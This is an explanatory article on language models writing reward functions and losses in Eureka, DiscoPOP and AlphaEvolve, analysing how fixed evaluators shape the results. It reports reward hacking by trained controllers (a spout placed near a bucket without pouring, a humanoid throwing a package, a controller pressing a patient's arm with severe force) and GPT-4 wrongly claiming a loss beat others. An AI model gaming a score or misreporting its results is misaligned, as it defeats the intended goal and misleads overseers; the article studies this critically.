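# Automated evaluators as the fixed target when language models search for objectives

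## How a language model searches for an objective

In language-model objective search, a language model writes code that defines the quantity another program should learn to raise or lower. Machine-learning researchers usually write this code by hand. An automatic procedure tests each proposal and returns a score, which the model uses in writing the next one. The best-known systems that work this way are Eureka, DiscoPOP, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, all from 2023 or later. In all four, the scoring procedure stays the same from round to round.

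In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) wanted a simulated five-fingered robot hand to spin a pen. Success is easy to score. A program counts a success each time the pen comes close enough to a target orientation, then sets the next target, and a fixed sequence of targets makes up one turn. Learning from that count is much harder, because an untrained hand moves its fingers more or less at random and almost never reaches a target. Nearly every attempt scores zero, whether the hand narrowly misses the target or drops the pen.

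So the group had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a denser reward, one that pays for partial progress at every moment. Their example for turning an object in the hand comes to

$$R = 0.5\,e^{-30d} + 0.3\,e^{-10m} - 0.2\,p$$

where $d$ is the error in the object's orientation, $m$ is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and $p$ is a penalty that depends on how fast the object turns. A hand that gets slightly closer to the target now earns slightly more. For the pen, a dense reward was still not enough. The group first trained the hand to bring the pen to random orientations and then continued, with the same reward, on the spinning sequence. When they trained on the spinning sequence from scratch, the hand never completed a single turn.

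### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. The reward function is the code that computes this number. Learning from examples instead uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and training reduces it. A training run is one full course of such adjustment under one reward function or loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, used to compare systems.

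Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) illustrate this search with a small experiment in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced DiscoPOP. They asked GPT-4 for loss functions for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a standard image network with each loss for five passes through the data, then reported its validation accuracy to GPT-4. GPT-4 began with a variant of the usual cross-entropy loss, tuned it, moved to a squared error, and then combined the two, which raised accuracy again. Even this ordinary task needs a loss to train on as well as accuracy to judge by, because a network cannot easily train on accuracy itself. A tiny change to its weights usually doesn't change which answers are right, so accuracy gives the training algorithm no direction.

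The search procedure is modeled on evolution. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the problem of joining 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a loop of four. Hill climbing would start with a random graph, add or remove a line, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat until no change helps. An evolutionary search keeps a population of attempts and makes altered copies of the better ones. FunSearch, and later AlphaEvolve, do this with programs that generate graphs, using a language model to make the alterations. Each alteration takes far more computation than adding a line, but the search may need thousands or millions of times fewer of them. The code that scores the attempts is called the fitness function, after the biological term.

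Evolving reward functions is older than language models. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) evolved alternative rewards that helped agents learn faster. A language model provides a much better first guess. GPT-4, for example, could read a simulator's source code and write a plausible reward for it straight away.

### The loop

Before the search starts, people supply a task description, an evaluator, and usually some code to work from. The evaluator is the procedure that scores each candidate objective, and the search uses these scores to select among candidates. The language model that writes the candidates is called the proposal model. In Eureka, it writes 16 reward functions per round. In DiscoPOP, it writes one loss function at a time, with earlier losses and their scores in the prompt.

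A quick check comes next, because some of the code will not run. Lu and colleagues run unit tests, such as whether the output has the right shape, and return the error message to the model if a test fails. For current AlphaEvolve users, Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends giving invalid code a huge fixed penalty, such as minus a trillion, and skipping all further tests. Code that is valid but faulty gets partial credit for the tests it passes. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* explains that a program passing four tests out of five is closer to correct than one passing none, and a search can use that difference to improve. As in the pen example, a search over programs stalls when every failure gets the same score.

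The remaining candidates go on to the step that takes the most compute. Eureka trains a robot controller from scratch with each new reward, and DiscoPOP fine-tunes a language model with each new loss. AlphaEvolve executes each candidate program, which can take seconds or on the order of 100 compute-hours (Novikov, Vũ, et al., 2025). The evaluator then scores the result.

The next prompt includes the score, often with other information. Eureka also records each component of the reward at intervals during training. The proposal model can then identify a term whose value never changed, and its instructions suggest rescaling, rewriting or dropping such a term. This extra feedback influences what the model writes next but not which candidate is selected. Eureka carries the top-scoring candidate from each round into the next, while AlphaEvolve keeps a database of scored programs and uses several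 at once.

Because the search selects code by score alone, the names in the winning code can be misleading. The code calls the penalty $p$ in the reward above an angular velocity penalty, and it switches on when the turning speed $w$ exceeds 0.5. But its value is then $e^{-5(w-0.5)}$, which is largest just above the threshold and falls almost to zero as the object spins faster. This is close to the reverse of what the name suggests. The term may have helped anyway or had little effect. The search doesn't determine which, since it compares only the scores of the trained hands.

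### One notation

Write $f$ for a candidate, $A(f)$ for the system that comes out when someone trains with $f$ or executes it, and $E$ for the evaluator. If $T$ is the set of candidates that the search has tried, the search returns

$$\hat f = \arg\max_{f \in T} E(A(f)).$$

The published systems use different letters for $E$:

| System | Candidate $f$ | Resulting system $A(f)$ | Evaluator $E$ | Original symbol |
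| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eureka | Reward function | Robot controller after a training run | Task score from the simulator | $F$ |
| DiscoPOP | Loss for training on human preferences | Language model after fine-tuning | Score on a dialogue benchmark, MT-Bench | $\eta$ |
| AlphaEvolve | Program, or marked blocks within one | Output of the program | User's scoring function | $h$ |

AlphaEvolve fits this description somewhat loosely. Its candidate is often a whole algorithm and only sometimes contains a loss or scoring rule, though the selection works the same way. Its $h$ usually runs the program as well as scoring it, so the division between $A$ and $E$ is partly a matter of convention. $h$ can also return several scores, in which case $E$ stands for whatever rule ranks one set of scores above another. Under Google's current instructions, the user's code combines the scores into a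 single number, which AlphaEvolve maximises.

The formula also leaves out the randomness in training. The same $f$ can produce a better or worse $A(f)$ from one run to the next. Ma and colleagues trained only once with each intermediate reward and five times with each final one, so a candidate can win a round partly because its one run was lucky.

### Why train on something other than the score

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, explained why training directly on $E$ can be a mistake even when $E$ is what counts. They took a fitness function as given and asked which reward function leads to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments once an agent has learned from it. Ma and colleagues restate this as the reward design problem. Given a world, a space of possible rewards, a learning algorithm and a fitness function, the task is to find the reward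 whose trained agent scores best. In the notation above, that is the $f$ with the highest $E(A(f))$.

Their test case was an agent in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every time step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not itself raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based only on food also penalised thirst, which the fitness function did not count. The best penalty was 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. Rewards that made quenching thirst too attractive produced agents that drank a lot and ate too little.

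*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a follow-up experiment with a different puzzle. In one condition, food appeared in closed boxes only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function they found favoured opening boxes, so the agent practised on empty ones and was ready when the food appeared.

Rewarding something other than the true objective can help because the learner is limited. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. When the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, a reward only for eating was optimal. When it planned fewer steps ahead, adding a bonus for actions it had not taken recently helped by keeping it exploring. They then removed the bird's ability to see a worm from a distance.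 With a reward only for eating, it averaged about one worm per 116,000 steps, far worse than moving at random. The best reward they found weighted the exploration bonus nearly seven times as heavily as eating, and with it the bird ate about one worm every 13 steps. A bird that could also keep track of which corridors it had checked ate about one every nine steps.

*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) describes this as separating two roles that a reward normally combines, guiding the agent and evaluating it. If the evaluating reward is among the options, the best guiding reward does at least as well, and for an agent without limits it does no better. The paper also considers the computation needed to search for the reward, which earlier work had ignored. In small grid worlds and the board game Othello, a designer with a fixed computation budget did better by using part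 of it for that search.

Both results are about the best option in the space, but a real search tries only part of it. DiscoPOP tested about a hundred losses, and Eureka sampled 400 rewards for each task. The results therefore don't guarantee that a language model will find a good reward, but they do explain why a search could be worth running and why the winning $f$ may look nothing like $E$. All of these gains are gains in $E$, however. The thirst penalty was good because it led to more eating, and if eating had been the wrong thing to count, a better reward would still have produced more of it.

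### Three things called an objective

The word "objective" can cause confusion because people use it for the candidate $f$, the evaluator $E$ and the intended goal, which is what the people who set up the search want, whether or not $E$ measures it. These three differ in one of Eureka's test tasks, in which two robot hands hold a kettle and a bucket. The task, as described, is to pour the water from the kettle into the bucket. The candidate is the reward GPT-4 writes, and the intended goal is water in the bucket. The evaluator returns success when the kettle's spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket. No term in it refers to water, so it would return success even if the hands held the spout in place and never tipped the kettle.

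Such a result, a higher score on the evaluator without progress towards the intended goal, is called reward hacking. The search cannot correct it, because the evaluator is fixed during a run. People can change the evaluator between runs, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, found that experts spent months working to close the gap between what they meant and what they had specified. People can also check whether the gains carry over to a held-out test, a measurement that the search never used for selection.

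All of this is easiest when the task is machine-gradable, meaning that a program can score every case without human review. Novikov and colleagues limit AlphaEvolve to such tasks and explicitly exclude work that needs manual experiments. This leaves out many tasks for which people might want an objective. How far does a fixed evaluator limit the objectives that a search can find? Does using a language-model judge, a model prompted to score or compare outputs, widen that range or only make the fixed target harder to recognize? The second question already applies to DiscoPOP, whose benchmark uses GPT-4 to grade the answers.

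## Eureka and the task score behind its reward functions

Eureka has the simplest evaluator of the four systems. For each task, the evaluator is a one- or two-line formula that the makers of a robotics benchmark wrote before the search began. Ma and colleagues call this formula the task fitness function, $F$.

### How one search runs

GPT-4 starts with a short task description and the source code of the simulated environment, without any reward that the benchmark's makers wrote. A script first cuts the code down to the part that computes what the robot can observe. This saves money and fits the code into the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. The code gives GPT-4 the names of the variables a reward may use, such as fingertip positions or torso height, and the prompt forbids any others. The remaining instructions are the same for every task: return the total reward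 and each of its components separately, and consider applying an exponential to a component to control its size. GPT-4 gets no example rewards and no hints about particular robots.

In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another. Some crash, but the chance that all of them crash shrinks exponentially with their number, and in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. A search lasts five rounds. Each round after the first starts from the best reward of the previous round, and the search returns the best reward from any round. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task because a single search can get stuck on a mediocre reward. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

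Between rounds, GPT-4 receives a training record with the values of every reward component and of $F$ at ten points during training, along with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. The prompt keeps only the latest winning reward and its record, so GPT-4 cannot see earlier attempts.

### One reward and its edits

One of the tasks is to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. Here $F$ is the distance gained per step, in effect the forward speed. In one search, the first round's reward contained a tracking term that stayed at zero throughout training. GPT-4 dropped it and wrote

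$$R_2 = e^{v} + e^{h}$$

where $v$ is the forward speed and $h$ the height of the torso. The second term was meant to keep the humanoid upright. The best score during training was 3.79. According to the record, the speed term had climbed from about 1 to more than 200, while the height term had stayed between 3.02 and 3.33. GPT-4 concluded that posture was having little effect, and revised the reward to

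$$R_3 = e^{v/5} + e^{h/10} - e^{\lVert a\rVert/5}$$

where $\lVert a\rVert$ is the overall size of the motor commands, so that the new term penalises effort. The score rose to 4.37.

In a code comment, GPT-4 explains dividing $h$ by 10 as a way to balance the effect of posture. On its own, the division makes the imbalance worse, because it flattens a term that was already nearly flat. But the speed term shrank far more, so posture did gain influence, though not quite for the reason GPT-4 gave. Late in training under $R_2$, a small gain in height raised the reward about 1.6% as much as an equal gain in speed. At the same speed under $R_3$, it raised the reward about a fifth as much. Each of these rewards had only one run, so we can't tell whether the higher score came from posture's greater influence, the effort penalty or a luckier training run.

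### Where the task score comes from

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks from two existing collections, nine from Isaac Gym and 20 from a two-handed manipulation benchmark they call Dexterity. Both collections came with scoring formulas, which vary by task in Isaac Gym and test for success in Dexterity. The first five rows below are Isaac tasks and the last two are from Dexterity.

| Task | What the robot has to do | Task score $F$ |
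| --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | How long the pole stays up |
| Quadcopter | Hover near a fixed point | Minus the distance to the point |
| Humanoid | Run as fast as possible | Distance gained per step |
| FrankaCabinet | Open a cabinet | 1 if the opening exceeds 0.39, otherwise 0 |
| ShadowHand | Turn an object to a target orientation | Number of successes in a row |
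| GraspAndPlace | Put an object into a bucket | 1 if the object is within 0.2 of the bucket, otherwise 0 |
| PushBlock | Push two blocks to their goals | 1 for both blocks, 0.5 for the left one only, 0 for the right one only |

Ma and colleagues describe the Dexterity scores as uniformly binary, but PushBlock's is not. It counts the left block more than the right, although nothing in the task description calls for this. The mismatch is worse in DoorCloseInward. Its description asks for a closed door to be opened, but its formula counts a success when the door handles are less than 0.5 apart, which presumably means that the door is shut. GPT-4 is given the description, but Eureka selects rewards by $F$, so a reward that followed the description faithfully would lose.

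Since $F$ is available as code, one could skip the search and train on it directly. Ma and colleagues include this as a baseline called Sparse. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka with GPT-5 on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Training on the success test alone gave a success rate of 17%, compared with 74% for the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards and 87% for Eureka's rewards.

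### What the headline numbers count

The original paper reports that Eureka beat expert-written rewards on 83% of the 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks, so this is a serious comparison. For the Isaac tasks, whose scores come in different units, the normalised score is

$$\frac{F_{\text{Eureka}} - F_{\text{Sparse}}}{\lvert F_{\text{Human}} - F_{\text{Sparse}}\rvert}$$

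A value of 0 means that Eureka's reward did no better than training on $F$ directly, and 1 normally means that it matched the expert's reward. One reward for FrankaCabinet scored 11.98, which would have dominated any average, so Ma and colleagues limited every task's score to between 0 and 3 when calculating the 52% figure.

The 83% seems to include ties, since Eureka matched or exceeded the expert reward on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, and 24 out of 29 is 83%. The comparison also uses the best of Eureka's five searches against a single expert reward. This is less unfair than it sounds, because the expert's code for PushBlock is full of disabled reward terms, which suggests a good deal of trial and error, and the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit the expert rewards.

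Other experiments removed or replaced parts of the method. When GPT-4 saw only $F$ at each point in training, without the component values, the average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest drops on the harder tasks. Two rounds of 16 rewards did better than one round of 32, so revision helped more than extra first attempts. Scores fell with the weaker GPT-3.5, but its rewards still matched or beat the experts' on most Isaac tasks.

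All of these results are measured in $F$, which Eureka also includes in its feedback to GPT-4 and uses to pick the winner of each round and the best of the five searches. Within each training run, the reported figure is the highest value of $F$ among ten saved versions of the controller. The main comparison has no held-out test. The five training runs for each final reward guard against a reward that won by luck, but not against a fault in $F$, because the retrained controllers are scored with the same formula.

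In the kettle task, one round of revision raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91 in a variant of the method that starts from the expert's reward. Success here means that the spout ends up near the bucket, and the experiment didn't measure how much water the hands pour.

### How new are the rewards?

Ma and colleagues also asked whether GPT-4 was only reproducing rewards that people had already published. For each step of a training run, they computed the Eureka reward and the expert reward, then correlated the two. On the Isaac tasks, most correlations were weak, and weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though the Eureka reward scored much higher on $F$. They conclude that Eureka can discover principles of reward design that run counter to human intuition.

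They print two of the negatively correlated rewards in full, and the code supports a more modest reading. The FrankaCabinet reward, with a correlation of −0.30, is

$$R = \frac{1}{1+20g} + e^{-20(l+r)} + e^{20x}$$

where $g$, $l$ and $r$ are distances from the gripper and its two fingers to the handle, and $x$ is how far the drawer is open. The first two terms can never exceed 1 each. When $x$ reaches 0.39, the third is about 2,400. Once the drawer starts to move, the reward is therefore almost entirely a steep function of $x$, which is the variable that $F$ tests. An expert might well have hesitated to write something so lopsided, and it evidently worked. But it is hardly a new idea about what opening a drawer involves.

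The other example, for ShadowHand, had a correlation of −0.26 and a normalised score of 1.45. Its code appears to contain a mistake. A term meant to bring the fingertips close to the object gives its full value when a fingertip is just over 0.1 units away, but only 37% of that when it is just under. A separate penalty for distant fingertips has the opposite effect. The reward may have succeeded because of this combination or despite it, and a high $F$ is compatible with both.

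Step-by-step correlation is also a rough test of novelty, because two reward functions can give credit at different moments and still favour the same behaviour. For example, one might reward progress along the way and the other only arrival. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, uses EPIC distance, a measure that removes much of this difference. It is 0 for rewards that lead to the same best behaviour and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, Eureka's rewards were about 0.2 away from the benchmark's own, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Ma and colleagues used different tasks, so this is not a direct recheck of their result, but by this measure Eureka's rewards look fairly conventional.

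In the same analysis, further rounds did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's. Closer rewards were not better either, since the rank correlation between distance and score was only −0.08. A search can therefore find its own way to a high score, and the best reward function need not resemble an expert's. But the search does not choose what the score measures. In the cabinet task, the goal was set as an opening of more than 0.39 before GPT-4 wrote any code.

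### Comments in place of a score

One experiment in the original paper, again with the running humanoid, removed $F$ from the search. GPT-4 wrote only one reward function per round, so no ranking was needed, and a person watched the trained humanoid and commented in everyday language.

The first reward was mostly for forward speed, and the humanoid moved in what the person called a forward squat jump. GPT-4 then added a bonus for alternating the legs and a penalty for having both feet off the ground. That produced a duck walk, with alternating legs and a very low torso. The person asked for upright running, but the humanoid hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then penalised uneven use of the legs, but dropped the earlier penalty for a low torso when it rewrote the code. The person noticed and asked for it back, and the fifth reward restored it.

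Ma and colleagues then showed two videos, one of this humanoid and one of the best humanoid from the ordinary search, in random order to 20 students who had not worked on the project. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower and so scored lower on $F$, which measures only speed.

The study covers one task, one conversation and one pair of videos, so it can't establish that comments are better than a score in general. It does establish that $F$ left out something about running that most viewers cared about. Nothing in the ordinary search selected for it, because a fast squat jump scores higher on $F$ than a slower, steadier run, however many rewards GPT-4 writes.

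To add terms for gait to $F$, someone would have to think of the squat jump, the duck walk and the one-legged hop in advance, but the person in the experiment named each of these only after seeing it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka needs an $F$ that exists and is easy to define, and they give running with a stable gait as an example of behaviour that is hard to put into a formula.

### Replacing the score with people's preferences

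*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) calls Eureka's need for a fitness measure a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because anyone who could write a good one could arguably write a good reward just as easily. This seems too strong as a general claim. In pen spinning, for example, a count of completed targets was easy to write but almost useless to learn from. The objection is stronger for driving, one of REvolve's test tasks, because good driving is easier to recognise than to define.

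Like Eureka, REvolve uses GPT-4 to write reward functions, but it has people score them. Evaluators watch pairs of clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one. The Elo system used in chess turns these choices into a score for each reward function. Evaluators also tick boxes for what was good or bad, and GPT-4 receives this feedback. REvolve maintains several populations of reward functions and sometimes combines two parents, whereas Eureka revises only the current best.

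Hazra and colleagues ran Eureka both ways, with an automatic score and with human feedback, and then had a fresh group of evaluators compare the final controllers. This comes closer to a held-out test than anything in the original Eureka study, although the new group was judging the same kind of clip. The version with human feedback had the higher Elo rating on all three tasks:

| Task | Eureka, automatic score | Eureka, human feedback | REvolve, human feedback |
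| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 1411 | 1499 | 1575 |
| Humanoid running | 1434 | 1557 | 1586 |
| Opening a door with a robot hand | 1443 | 1522 | 1594 |

On the usual Elo scale, the gaps between the two versions of Eureka mean that viewers would choose the one with human feedback in about 61% to 67% of comparisons. That version also did better on the hand-written score, which it had not used for selection. The experiment used only two random seeds. The version with human feedback also changed both the ranking and the comments that GPT-4 received, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

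Human evaluation takes a lot of people's time. REvolve used ten evaluators per generation, each judging 20 pairs, for a total of 1,400 judgements over the seven generations of a search. The evaluators are still outside the search, because GPT-4 can write a reward whose controller they like better but cannot change what they like.

### What later systems changed

Most successors have kept $F$ as the fixed target and worked on the search. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) gives the model a memory of the variables used in earlier rewards, then keeps the highest-scoring reward. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) takes its fitness measures from the benchmark suite, as Eureka did. *R^2E* (2026) replaces Eureka's batch of similar requests with parallel, specialised roles for the model. Outside robotics, *LLM-Driven Automated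 Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) applies Eureka's formulation to routing traffic through low-orbit satellites, with simulated network performance as $F$.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* catalogues twelve methods that revise rewards based on the results. Eight of them, counting the automated version of REvolve, rank their candidates by the benchmark's score. One shows the model the score but doesn't use it to rank, one relies on a person's written comments, and two have a vision or language model do the ranking.

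The researchers also compared six of the methods. Five had nearly equal amounts of training, and the sixth, CARD, used about a tenth as much. The automated version of REvolve was the strongest overall, and the others were hard to tell apart. The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped, including using task success as the fitness score. Many of the more elaborate ways to generate or select rewards had small or inconclusive effects. The supplied score therefore seems to be one of the more valuable parts of the system, although the final comparison also uses benchmark scores, which favours methods that had access to them.

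Some groups have tried to do without a supplied score. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, trained agents for a racing game where the goal might be to win with good sportsmanship. They assume that no $F$ is available during the search, because success may be too vague to express as a number or take too many resources to measure. In each round, a model uses video and driving data to pick the best agent, and a person then gives written feedback on it. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, have a language model derive the performance measures from the task description, without human feedback.

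When the search still uses the supplied task score, a better proposal model has not fixed that score's omissions. Lee and colleagues ran Eureka with GPT-5 on a task whose instructions told a humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while maintaining contact. The success test checked only whether the package arrived, and Eureka's humanoid threw it. Across four such whole-body tasks, Eureka succeeded slightly more often than the group's own method, which analyses video of the behaviour, but another model rated Eureka lower for following the instructions, at 0.47 against 0.70. Eureka also received no description of what its controllers were doing, so missing feedback may explain part of the gap.

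Human ratings in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* support the same conclusion. Two of the researchers watched the trained controllers and judged whether each had completed its task. On Meta-World, their ratings tracked the benchmark score closely, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.36 on a benchmark of assistive tasks, such as scratching an itch, and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Nine humanoid controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Two raters are very few, but the researchers also ran a check that did not depend on taste. They wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. In the itch-scratching task, a high-scoring controller at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000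 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

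## DiscoPOP and the benchmark behind its training losses

Lu and colleagues searched for losses that train a language model on human preferences, and they named one of the results DiscoPOP, short for Discovered Preference Optimization. Eureka's evaluators read a distance or a speed from a simulator, but no such variable exists for the quality of a chatbot's answers, so Lu and colleagues took their scores from a benchmark that GPT-4 grades.

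### Learning from pairs of answers

In preference training, each prompt $x$ comes with an answer $y_w$ that a rater preferred and an answer $y_l$ that the rater rejected. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model $r$ to predict the raters' choices. They assume that a rater prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. They then train the language model to produce answers with high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the reference model. A constant $\beta$ scales the penalty.

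Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the two stages. The second stage has an exact solution: the best model's probabilities are the reference model's, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to add up to one. Turned around, this gives a way to read a reward off any trained model. Let $g(y)$ be the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the probability of an answer $y$, compared with the reference model. The implied reward of $y$ is then $\beta\,g(y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the two answers' rewards, which leaves $\beta\rho$, with

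$$\rho = g(y_w) - g(y_l)$$

Before training, the two models are identical and $\rho$ is zero. If training makes the preferred answer eight times as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, $\rho$ is $\log 16$, or about 2.77. DPO trains the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, so its loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)$, which equals $\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$.

Other functions $f$ of $\beta\rho$ can take its place. Training then minimises the average of $f(\beta\rho)$ over all the pairs, and several well-known methods differ only in $f$. In the table, $z$ stands for $\beta\rho$ and $\beta=0.05$, as in Lu and colleagues' search.

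| Method | $f(z)$ | Loss before training | Loss at $\rho=\log 16$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | 0.693 | 0.626 |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | 1 | 0.861 |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | $(z-\tfrac12)^2$ | 0.25 | 0.131 |

As $\rho$ grows, DPO's loss never quite stops falling. SLiC's reaches zero at $\rho=20$, after which the pair has no further effect, and IPO's starts to rise again beyond $\rho=10$. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) gives IPO in the form above, while Lu and colleagues write $(z-1)^2$. Halving $\beta$ in the first version gives the second, up to a constant factor. The code shown to GPT-4 uses $\tfrac12$, as in the first version.

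### About a hundred losses

In the group's CIFAR-10 pilot, the three best losses also worked with other network architectures and in training runs 20 times as long. Without scores as feedback, GPT-4 did worse and stopped refining its ideas.

For preference training, each candidate is a Python function that takes the log-probabilities of both answers under both models and returns a loss. GPT-4's first prompt contains the code and scores of four existing losses, the value of $\beta$ (0.05), and encouragement to be creative and draw on the literature on classification losses. The group then uses each new loss to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that can already follow instructions, on about 7,000 preference pairs. One run takes about half an hour on eight A100 GPUs. GPT-4 gets back a single number, without the training record that Eureka provides.

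The search that produced DiscoPOP scores each candidate loss by training a model with it and testing that model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten, and the score is the average. GPT-4 also writes the candidate losses, but it grades only the trained models' answers, not its own code. Because the candidates cannot change how GPT-4 grades, this 2024 search already had a language-model judge as its fixed target. Lu and colleagues justify using MT-Bench by its high correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes. But that correlation comes from comparing different chatbots, which vary far more than one model retrained with slightly different losses.

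In one logged run, GPT-4 first proposed subtracting a margin of 0.1 from $\rho$ in DPO's loss. With $\beta$ at 0.05, this shifts $z$ by only 0.005 and changes the gradient at the start of training by about a quarter of one percent. The new loss was in effect DPO again, yet it scored 7.709, compared with 7.888 for DPO itself, which shows how noisy the score is. GPT-4 then wrote, wrongly, that the new loss had beaten SLiC and IPO, which had scored 7.881 and 7.840. Its next proposal, a margin that varied from pair to pair, scored 7.519. It then added the DPO and SLiC losses together (7.738) and, after that, weighted the DPO part more heavily (7.856).

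GPT-4's misreading could influence what it wrote next but had no effect on any score. Noise in the scores is a more serious problem. The official DPO version of the same model scored 7.810. It is the third model trained with essentially the same loss, and the three scores span 0.18. If that spread is typical, the best of a hundred DPO runs would score about 8.0 by luck alone, which is close to the 7.978 scored by the best loss in the search.

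The preference pairs, starting model, $\beta$ and learning rate, among other things, also stayed the same for every candidate. GPT-4 could propose losses somewhat outside the $f(\beta\rho)$ family, and the top-scoring loss also depends on how much $\rho$ varies within a batch. But GPT-4 could use only those four log-probabilities in a loss, and it could not choose other data.

### The loss they chose

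The loss that became DiscoPOP is

$$f(z) = \bigl(1-\sigma(z/\tau)\bigr)\log(1+e^{-z}) + \sigma(z/\tau)\,e^{-z}$$

with $\tau=0.05$. The first term is DPO's logistic loss and the second is an exponential loss. The weight $\sigma(z/\tau)$ shifts between them. When the model strongly favours the rejected answer, the weight is close to zero and the loss is practically the same as DPO's. At $\rho=0$ the two terms have equal weight. When the model clearly favours the preferred answer, the exponential takes over. Its slope there is between one and two times that of the logistic loss, so training pushes harder on pairs that the model already has in the right order.

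Near zero, the DiscoPOP loss rises as the model improves, from a dip at $\rho=-2.37$ to a hump at $\rho=1.44$. At $\rho=\log 16$, where all three losses in the first table have fallen, it is 0.856, up from 0.847 before training. (These values are for $\beta=0.05$. Lu and colleagues label the positions of the dip and hump as values of $\beta\rho$, but they fit the formula only as values of $\rho$.) At the start of training, when every pair has $\rho=0$, a small gradient descent step makes the model slightly favour the rejected answers.

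The hump makes the function non-convex. A convex function has no separate dips, so going downhill always leads towards its lowest value. DPO, SLiC and IPO are all convex functions of $z$. A researcher who drew DiscoPOP's curve on paper would probably have taken the hump for a mistake, so the search found a function that people were unlikely to try.

It is less clear whether the hump helps. Lu and colleagues suggest that it might introduce useful randomness or act as a kind of curriculum. They also trained a small model to write positive film reviews, and found that 1.35% of the training pairs ended up between the dip and the hump. A separate sentiment classifier gave the two answers in those pairs unusually similar scores, with an average gap of 0.98 compared with 3.9 for the rest. They take this as evidence that the loss sets doubtful pairs aside. However, two of the averages in their table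 appear to be swapped, because the group averages don't otherwise match the overall average. If so, the pairs below the dip, which the model had firmly in the wrong order, had an average gap of only 1.14. Similar answers would then be common among all the pairs the model failed to learn, whether or not the loss had a hump.

The film-review experiment also revealed a problem that could not have shown up in the search. GPT-4's code for five of the seven best losses, including DiscoPOP, did not use $\beta$ in the usual way, and one of them omitted it. The search always used $\beta=0.05$, so this did not affect any score. The group later rewrote the formulas, introducing $\tau$, but DiscoPOP still had trouble converging when $\beta$ was 0.01 or less, or 2.5 or more. At 0.01 the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews. Judging from the formula, this may be because the hump had moved from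 $\rho=1.44$ to $\rho=7.2$. To get past it, the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of more than a thousand, compared with about four at the original setting.

### Two benchmarks, two rankings

Lu and colleagues then tested their seven best losses on other tasks. One was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a reference answer, in this case written by GPT-4. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

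| Loss | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 11.41% |
| AQL | 7.953 | 13.63% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.89% |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 15.55% |
| CELL | 7.925 | 12.26% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 14.78% |
| PFL | 7.900 | 10.67% |
| DPO, the group's own run | 7.888 | 12.81% |
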